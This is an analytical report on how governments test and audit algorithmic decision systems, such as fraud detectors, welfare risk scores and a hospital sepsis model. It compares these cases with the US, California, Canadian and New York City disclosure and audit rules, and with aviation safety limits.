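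MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. That rate covers only cases in which the computer made the determination, as the Associated Press (2017) noted, so it does not apply to all 53,633.

Most of a fraud detector's flags can be wrong even when the software works. About 85% were wrong for the benefits office's tool, so Michigan's 93% doesn't by itself show that its software was badly broken. Michigan's mistake was to treat a flag as a finding of fraud.

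Involving staff was not an adequate safeguard against false accusations of fraud. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the state, after finishing a wider review, put the error rate at 85% for about 40,000 findings made by the computer alone and 44% for about 22,600 findings in which staff had some involvement. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain all of the gap.

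Better checks beforehand would almost certainly have caught this. If the agency had picked 20 of the computer's findings at random and reworked them by hand, it should have expected 17 to 19 to be wrong. The rule that silence meant fraud was part of the system's design, so anyone who knew the design could have questioned it without a test. A pilot of a few weeks would have shown how many people would miss the questionnaire, which old case files would not have shown.

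In autumn 2015 the agency said its employees would start double-checking the findings. An audit the following spring concluded that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

Claimants brought a class action in 2015. The state disputed for years whether they had sued in time and whether they could claim money. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim money, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. By the University of Michigan's count, the people affected waited nearly nine years for the settlement.

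MiDAS largely followed rules that people had written, so M-25-21 would not cover a similar federal program today.

### Rotterdam hands over its model

The consulting firm Accenture built a machine-learning model for Rotterdam that scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Officials used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. Some investigations were document checks, but others included home visits. Lighthouse Reports was told that investigators counted toothbrushes during these visits. Some of the people flagged had their benefits cut or stopped, or were told to repay large sums, because of small errors.

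The city paused the model in 2021. According to an account of the investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, a scholarly chapter by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says instead that the city discontinued the model in 2023 after journalists exposed it. If the 2021 date is right, the journalists can at most have made the pause permanent, and the auditors deserve much of the credit for stopping the model.

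The journalists did learn far more about how the model worked. Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a government risk-scoring system, and filed more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam gave them most of what they wanted, some of it by accident, as Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

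Because they had the model itself, the journalists could change one characteristic of a claimant, keep the others the same and see how the score changed. They concluded that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity. It used gender directly and ethnicity indirectly, through inputs such as how well a person spoke Dutch. According to WIRED, which worked on the investigation, the model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance.

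Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found these biases before it used the model, by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Their argument is convincing for an input such as gender, which anyone could have seen in a list. But a list does not show how strongly an input affects the score, and Amsterdam's later model was biased even though its developers had left out gender and nationality. To measure the effect, the city would have had to query the model systematically, as the journalists eventually did. Any auditor with permission to submit made-up claimants could have done the same without seeing the model's internal workings.

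Even the journalists could not work out how many honest people the model had put under suspicion. They would have needed to know which of the 30,000 recipients were honest, and Rotterdam knew this only for those it had investigated.

### People nobody investigated

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in a 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. An agency's decisions determine which outcomes it can observe, which distorts both a model's training data and its measured accuracy.

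Suppose a city has 2,000 claims, half from the north and half from the south, with the same amount of fraud in both. Investigators distrust the north, so they check four times as many claims there as in the south, choosing at random within each district.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims (the city does not know this) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
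| Claims investigated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Fraud found | 20 | 5 | 25 |

If the developers treat every claim without a fraud finding as honest, fraud appears to affect 2% of northern claims and 0.5% of southern ones. The model then scores northern claims as four times as risky as southern ones, although the real fraud rates are equal.

Suppose the finished model flags every claim from the north. It catches 20 of the 25 frauds in the city's records, or 80%, but only 50 of the 100 that actually occurred, which is no better than flagging half of all claims at random. If investigators then follow the model and spend even more time in the north, they will find more fraud there and take this as confirmation.

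Training only on the 500 investigated claims would solve the problem here, because the fraud rate among them is 5% in both districts. This works only because the investigators chose claims at random within each district. Real investigators act on suspicion, and sometimes on things that never enter the file, such as a caller sounding nervous. The claims they pick then differ from the rest in ways that adjusting the recorded data cannot correct.

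An agency can avoid this problem by investigating some claims at random, including ones the model rates as low-risk. In this example, 300 random checks in each district would find about 15 frauds in each, and the apparent difference between the districts would disappear. The checks would take up investigators' time, and about 570 of the 600 would be on honest people.

Because courts cannot release defendants at random to see what happens, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using the differences between judges. If judges get similar cases, a lenient judge's records show how a wider range of defendants behaved after release than a strict judge's records do. Researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released and remove those the model rates riskiest, until the number left matches the number a strict judge would have released. They can then compare the reoffending rate of the people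 who remain with that of the people the strict judge released.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they repay later. In the financial year 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores the requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP also sends some random cases to its staff.

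DWP also refers a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk. Staff do not see the risk rating or know whether the model made the referral. This is a good design because the random sample lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses, and hiding the rating keeps staff from just agreeing with it.

DWP released an early fairness analysis only after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, about which the department had "no immediate concerns". Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

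In July 2025 DWP published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It compares how often the model refers each group and how often those referrals are "correct", meaning that an employee refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
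| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were correct much less often. The extreme figure for people over 65 is less reliable because they made up only 0.1% of cases. DWP admitted that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. DWP could have found the age problem before launch by running the model on past requests, since every applicant gives a date of birth.

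Whether the DWP model appears fair to non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Its referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as its referrals of UK nationals, so it appears fair by that measure. However, it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they were at least 2.27 times as likely to be referred and then cleared. The model therefore does badly on the measure Amsterdam tried to equalise for its own model, the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged.

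DWP judged the result for couples "good" because both figures are below 1, which is a weak test. The model referred couples 83% as often as single people, but multiplying the two figures shows that a couple's request was only about a fifth as likely to be referred and then refused. If refusals are a fair guide to fraud, the model referred far too many couples.

It is uncertain whether refusals are a fair guide to fraud, because if an employee wrongly refuses an honest applicant, the analysis counts the referral as correct. The analysis also gives no absolute rates. DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, but that could mean 29% of referrals against 10% of all requests, or 2.9% against 1%. The annex seems to describe a sample that is half high-risk requests and half low-risk ones. The model could not be more than twice as effective as an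 unweighted sample of that kind, so DWP must have weighted the sample or meant something else by "equal proportions".

The largest gap in DWP's testing is that it covered only one of the characteristics protected by equality law, age. Applicants can answer questions on ethnicity and other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of those referred had done so, and the department considered the answers too incomplete to use. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could narrow this gap by contacting a random sample of applicants and working hard to get answers from most of them. A few thousand answers would reveal disparities as large as those by nationality.

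A wrong referral usually does little damage. The median delay for approved requests was one day, though the median does not show how long the longest delays were. The benefits also look small. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. Trendall reports that the department would not say whether this exceeded the cost of the tool. Total advances fraud has fallen to between zero and £60 million a year, but DWP infers that range from wider statistics and attributes most of the fall to other controls.

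In 2026 the department released the model's entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with 17 fields redacted. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) also reported to the committee on the model's effectiveness. The IMA, which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed an inquiry in August after concluding from confidential data that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). This answers only part of the concern, because DWP's own figures show that the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, whichever inputs cause the difference.

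In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no such figures and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement does not cover the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a check before payment.

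IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the UK Department for Work and Pensions is testing AI to choose existing Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making every decision. The model could affect many claimants, since those reviews had covered 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

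### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

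Epic tested its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems before selling it. It reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it.

Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so 88% of the alerts were false. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. An alert could have helped only the 183 flagged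 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

Both tests were large, so chance cannot explain the difference. The results differed mainly because the tests measured different things. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, but did not think its analysis was wrong. A billing code shows that the hospital charged for treating sepsis and is a poor guide to when the illness began. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that Epic disputed the study.

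A model can look accurate by "predicting" what doctors already suspect, so the timing of its predictions matters. In a 2024 study in NEJM AI, Kamran and colleagues, also at the University of Michigan, tested this on Epic's model. It scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the score was close to chance.

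The health news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled the model in 2022. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later study of nine hospitals supports that advice. The University of Michigan reports that the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work well at another.

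Any hospital could have discovered the poor performance by running the system for a few months without showing staff its output. The hospital would have needed only its own patients' records and someone to work out which patients had sepsis, and when.

### Which checks would have caught the faults

| Earliest way to find the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| A test or a careful reading before use | Most of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong; Rotterdam's model used gender; DWP's model referred too many older people; Epic's model missed most sepsis cases at the Michigan hospital |
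| More access or better data | Epic's definition of sepsis hid the weakness; Rotterdam's past investigations were a skewed sample; nobody can say how DWP's model treats ethnic groups |
| Observation in use | Epic's alerts surged during the pandemic; DWP's model saved little money |

The faults in the first row did the most visible harm, and most of the missing checks would have taken little effort. This may partly reflect which systems get investigated, because lawyers and reporters notice an error rate of 93%, while a subtle bias can go undetected for years.

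More access and more data are different remedies, although the second row combines them. A hospital that had seen Epic's development records could have questioned the billing codes at once. But even an auditor with full access could not determine how DWP's model treats Black applicants, because DWP does not have enough of the data needed.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a fault that nobody could have tested for beforehand. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), a second paper by Wong and others, found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. COVID-19 causes some of the same symptoms as sepsis. No test set from 2019 included patients with COVID-19, but a hospital that counted its alerts every day would have noticed the jump within a week or two.

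### When prediction is the wrong tool

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that better tests would not make certain systems acceptable. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Examples include risk scores for bail or for child neglect. Agencies justify these systems by their accuracy. The paper sets out seven objections to that justification and applies them to eight real systems.

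A good test would settle some of the objections, such as that a model works worse for some groups or on new kinds of cases. Other objections concern the step from prediction to decision, which a test set does not cover. In Dane County, for example, bail seemed to have little effect on how people behaved, even if a score might predict their behavior well.

Another objection is that the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data show only whom the police arrested. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate its residents as more dangerous, and it will still get a perfect score when tested against arrest records.

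People also find it hard to contest a forecast. Unlike a claimant who can prove that a payslip is genuine, a detained defendant has no way to show that they would have stayed out of trouble.

These objections do not apply equally to the four systems above. MiDAS judged what people had already done, and an official could have checked its findings. The Dutch and British fraud models are similar, because an investigator can look for the fraud. Epic's model forecasts, but a doctor can examine the patient before acting on an alert. The objections are much stronger against forecasts used in detention and child protection, where the decision often prevents anyone from learning whether the forecast was right.

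Coglianese and Lai reply to critics of this kind in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that the fair comparison is with human decisions, which are also inconsistent, biased and hard to explain. A judge who sets bail without a score is still predicting what the defendant will do. This reply is strong if a human forecast is the only alternative, but weaker if the agency could manage without any forecast, for instance by sending every defendant a reminder of the court date. DWP considered asking all applicants for evidence before it paid an advance and rejected the idea as inefficient. Its published comparison is between the model and random selection, so it does not show whether the model does better than experienced caseworkers would.

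The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that continuing quality checks protect benefit claimants better than individual appeals do, because few people appeal and those who do are not typical. Suppose the benefits office stopped payments to all 5,850 people its tool flagged, and 5% of the 4,950 honest ones appealed and won. That would correct about 250 mistakes and leave 4,700. If the office instead re-examined 200 flagged cases chosen at random, it would find about 170 mistakes and could stop the practice for everyone.

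Quality checks only help if the agency wants to find errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) examined the quality-checking programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. It found no clear sign that the programme reduced the number of decisions that courts sent back, and concluded that the board had designed the programme largely to report a high accuracy rate.

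Claimants also need appeals to get their money back, a reason Mashaw's comparison leaves out. Checking 20 findings a month could have stopped MiDAS in its first weeks, but it would not have returned wages the state had already seized.

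## Whether the required vetting is carried out

Simple checks would have exposed most of the faults in the Michigan, Rotterdam and DWP systems, and many governments now require such checks. Outsiders can rarely tell whether agencies carry them out, because few agencies publish their tests. Agencies do publish lists of their AI systems, with short answers about each system's safeguards, and official auditors occasionally check those answers.

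The US federal lists cover the most systems. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of the reported uses as high-impact, about 12%. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. But agencies had begun publishing these entries in January, before they had to comply, so the figure measures the work that remained rather than violations of the rules.

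### The April 2026 deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put M-25-21's seven minimum practices in place for each high-impact use, or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that the news site asked about their progress. Their positions soon after the deadline varied widely:

| Agency | Position |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
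| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its monitoring plan and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
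| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, including a Microsoft Copilot assistant |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk labels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update |

A missing update doesn't prove that an agency skipped the checks, since it may have documented them internally. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute. But agencies had known the deadline for a year, and the Biden memo had set similar requirements a year before that.

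Waivers were rare, and few agencies reported any. The Energy Department reported waiving the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos, but it had also labelled the tool not high-impact. If that label was right, the tool did not need a waiver.

The shortage of waivers is weak evidence that agencies were complying, because an official who wants to avoid the work has little reason to ask for one. A waiver exempts a system only from the practices it names and requires yearly paperwork, while relabelling the system exempts it from all seven practices at once.

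### What the VA and NASA entries show

The VA gave more answers than any other agency in the table, completing nine fields for each of 90 uses, or 810 in total. The uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. The answers show whether the VA reported testing a tool, but an agency could truthfully report a test after trying the tool on 5,000 of its own patients' scans or after watching a vendor demonstrate it on 50. To judge the tool, a reader would also need to know how many tumours it missed, on how many patients, and how many the same doctors missed without it.

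Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden memo, told FedScoop that the VA's 2024 entries described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but that its 2025 entries lacked this detail. She conceded that the VA may still take the same care and have stopped describing it. The same article, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, reports that NASA listed 425 uses, most of them in research, and first identified three as potentially high-impact. NASA then decided that those three did not meet the definition, and it now lists one that does.

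A NASA spokesperson said this use had proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. If the system was already in full use, M-25-21 required NASA to finish the work, obtain a waiver or stop using it. An inventory is most useful for exposing missing steps like these, which anyone can find by comparing the entry with the rule. Once NASA lists the review as complete, readers will no longer see that gap, and they still won't know how good the review was.

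A high completion rate can also mislead, because an agency that labels almost nothing high-impact has almost nothing to document and can easily report full compliance. The VA, by contrast, labelled 59% of its inventory high-impact and then had to document dozens of medical tools.

### Homeland Security's late update

DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had filled in most safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses and had changed what some entries covered.

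Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had previously published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices. ICE also gave no reason, and it deleted the reader's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". The change might be proper if ICE had cut back its use of the reader, but nothing in the entry shows that it had.

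ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. DHS retired two other high-impact ICE systems. One had scored immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other screened job applicants' résumés. The rule may have worked as intended by prompting DHS to retire them, but DHS did not explain why it did so, and the tools may simply have been of little use.

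One entry did become stricter when the Transportation Security Administration relabelled a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process "not applicable".

Auditors have found that DHS's inventories are unreliable in more basic ways. An earlier GAO review found that the department did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of two cybersecurity entries was not AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS had left out of public reporting without formal justification.

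In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information, although ICE's impact assessment for its Mobile Fortify app was still unfinished. An inventory can be complete without a finished assessment because agencies can list the assessment as "in progress". ICE has since reported that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for the app, but it has not published any results from them. It also says it does not test or evaluate the underlying models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

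A new DHS directive may make exceptions easier to grant. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the directive, which took effect in September, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's stricter conditions should still apply to the seven minimum practices. The waiver power matters more for DHS's own rules, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

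### "A principal basis"

Agencies most often exempt a system from the US rules by deciding that its output is not "a principal basis" for any decision. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. DHS alone listed 46 in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers find people to deport. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses, which officers check before acting.

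*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this kind of defence a fallacy. The answer should depend on what officers could find without the tool. If ELITE only saves them from retyping an address already on the warrant, the department's reasoning is plausible. If it determines which of several thousand people they visit first, it affects those people a great deal, even if every address is correct.

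The Department of Health and Human Services shows how narrowly an agency can read the definition of "high-impact" AI. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* counts two high-impact uses among nearly 450, neither of them yet deployed. None of the four uses that had the equivalent label in 2024 kept it in 2025. One organises information about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. Another, still in development, would make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, which could eliminate an applicant before any person reads the essay. The department did not even list it as presumed high-impact.

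Some relabelling is reasonable. Few people would call a general office assistant like Copilot a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the Energy Department was probably right to relabel it. Of the about 200 risky uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 lists, 85% kept their label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and in more than half of these cases they argued that the system was not a principal basis for a decision. Friedler would prefer to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. That test would cover more harmless tools but leave less room for argument.

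Small agencies may lack the staff to classify their systems well. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general told the agency to improve its classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### The August 2026 hiring guidance

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has advised agencies how to apply the definition of high-impact AI to recruitment. Under the guidance, as summarised in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), AI that drafts job announcements, evaluates applicants, checks files before an offer or analyses hiring statistics is generally not high-impact, although OMB's memo presumes that employment decisions are.

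OPM argues that human oversight can exempt a use from high-impact status. It reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own review justifies the decision. But an official who cannot follow how an opaque model ranked the applicants cannot evaluate its logic, so by OPM's own test the use should often stay high-impact.

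The argument is also stronger for the people an agency hires than for those it rejects. Suppose a model ranks 400 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 20 files. The official's review may justify the choice among those 20, but the other 380 were rejected on the model's score alone. An agency could check those rejections by having staff read 50 randomly chosen low-ranked files without seeing the scores, but it does not have to if it has decided that the model is not high-impact.

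OPM gives practical reasons for flexibility. Its *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* says that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating every AI use in hiring as high-impact. It adds that the high-impact label does not prohibit a use. For uses that remain high-impact, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* gives agencies model wording for requesting a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but was troubled that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates without any of the safeguards.

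Standard wording saves time but makes the documents less informative. If twenty agencies submit nearly the same paragraph, a reader cannot tell which of them thought about the risks.

The exemption depends on having enough reviewers. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If there are too few reviewers to examine each case, agencies lose both a safeguard and their main reason for leaving systems out of the high-impact category.

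### Tests that agencies struggle to run and forget

GAO reported in April 2026 that officials at all five agencies it covered had trouble choosing methods for testing AI, both before and after purchase. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined tests suitable for all AI systems do not yet exist. An agency acting in good faith can therefore meet the testing requirement with a poor test.

Agencies also fail to record what they learn about their AI tools. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment tool had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings, but they did not document what they had told the vendor about it. When the VA retired its tool for detecting suicidal thoughts, it kept no record of the lessons, although it was buying several other AI products for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined in depth required staff to collect such lessons systematically.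 All four agreed to change their policies, and DHS planned to do so by July 2026.

GAO also describes better practice. The Maven programme, which finds potential military targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. This let it compare results while it could still reject any of the products.

Access was already a problem before the present rules. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined early data from the 2024 inventories, which covered 227 systems that could affect rights or safety. Agencies had no access to the source code of at least 105 systems, or 63% of the systems for which they answered the question. For at least 25 systems, nobody had documented the quality or intended use of the training and test data.

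Vendors argued that agencies should decide case by case what to demand. They offered "scorecards" that describe a model's data and methods without technical details. That is reasonable for a low-risk product, but an agency can't use a summary written by the seller to check the seller's claims.

### California goes from zero to six

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the first report, covered 198 of the 204 agencies surveyed, and none of the 198 declared a high-risk system.

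The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. Three are used in prisons and parole, including COMPAS, which the state uses to choose rehabilitation programmes. Two check for cheating by university students, and one flags possible fraud in unemployment claims.

Some of these systems had been in use for years. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least ten years. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people around Christmas 2020. Both departments had answered the first survey. The zero therefore reflected how agencies had interpreted the definition, and the state's 97% response rate made it look more reliable than it was.

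The technology department has since added interviews, but only with agencies that declare a system. These interviews can remove a system from the list but are unlikely to uncover one that an agency failed to declare. In the second round, six agencies withdrew seven systems after reassessing them. Most of these withdrawals look justified. The withdrawn systems included two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity product and a camera system with its AI features switched off.

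California publishes more about each system than most US agencies do, so gaps in its vetting are easier to see. The state university notes that studies of Turnitin, which detects AI-written essays, found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers. The university lists encryption, staff training and appeals among its safeguards, but no accuracy test of its own. The employment department says it monitors false positives with its vendor, but gives no rate.

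The parole agency tests its software by checking that it recommends the response the rules prescribe for a given violation and risk score. This can show that the software follows the rules. To learn whether the rules lead to good parole decisions, someone would also have to examine what happened to the people on parole.

### Canada's missing denominator

Canadian departments must publish the results of their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so it should be possible to count how many have complied. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University released a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government. By then, the federal government had published 18 assessments. Its own AI register, launched in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems.

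Many of the 303 tools probably did not need an assessment, so the 6% obtained by dividing 18 by 303 is not a compliance rate. The directive covers only administrative decisions, and it originally left out systems that departments had acquired before April 2020. The immigration department, for instance, maintains that Chinook contains no decision-making algorithm. To calculate the compliance rate, an outsider would need, for each registered system, either a link to its assessment or the department's reason for not doing one.

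### New York City's bias audits

Unlike the federal and Canadian rules, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit with published numbers. The city has enforced the law, which applies mainly to private employers, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

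The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

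The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The published audits may also be unrepresentative, because an employer that dislikes its results has a strong reason to conclude that the law does not apply.

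The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Operators on the city's complaint line also failed to direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the right agency. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, although a rejected applicant would seldom know that an employer had used an automated tool without an audit.

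## Audit standards for aircraft, medical devices, banks and company accounts

The main rules for public-sector AI are less than ten years old, but regulators of aircraft, medical devices, banks and company accounts have dealt for much longer with things they cannot fully test. Nobody can fly an airliner through every combination of faults or check every invoice that a multinational pays. Aviation regulators look closely at how engineers built the software. Device regulators want either clinical evidence or a device that closely resembles one already on sale. Banks rely on expert critics, often their own staff. Auditors of company accounts check samples, knowing that investors may sue them if they are careless.

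### Aircraft: a limit for each degree of harm

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* explains how manufacturers can show the agency that a large airliner's systems are safe enough. Engineers list the ways each system can fail and classify each failure by its effects. The limit for a "major" failure, which might injure passengers, is about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For a "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, it is about once in a billion hours.

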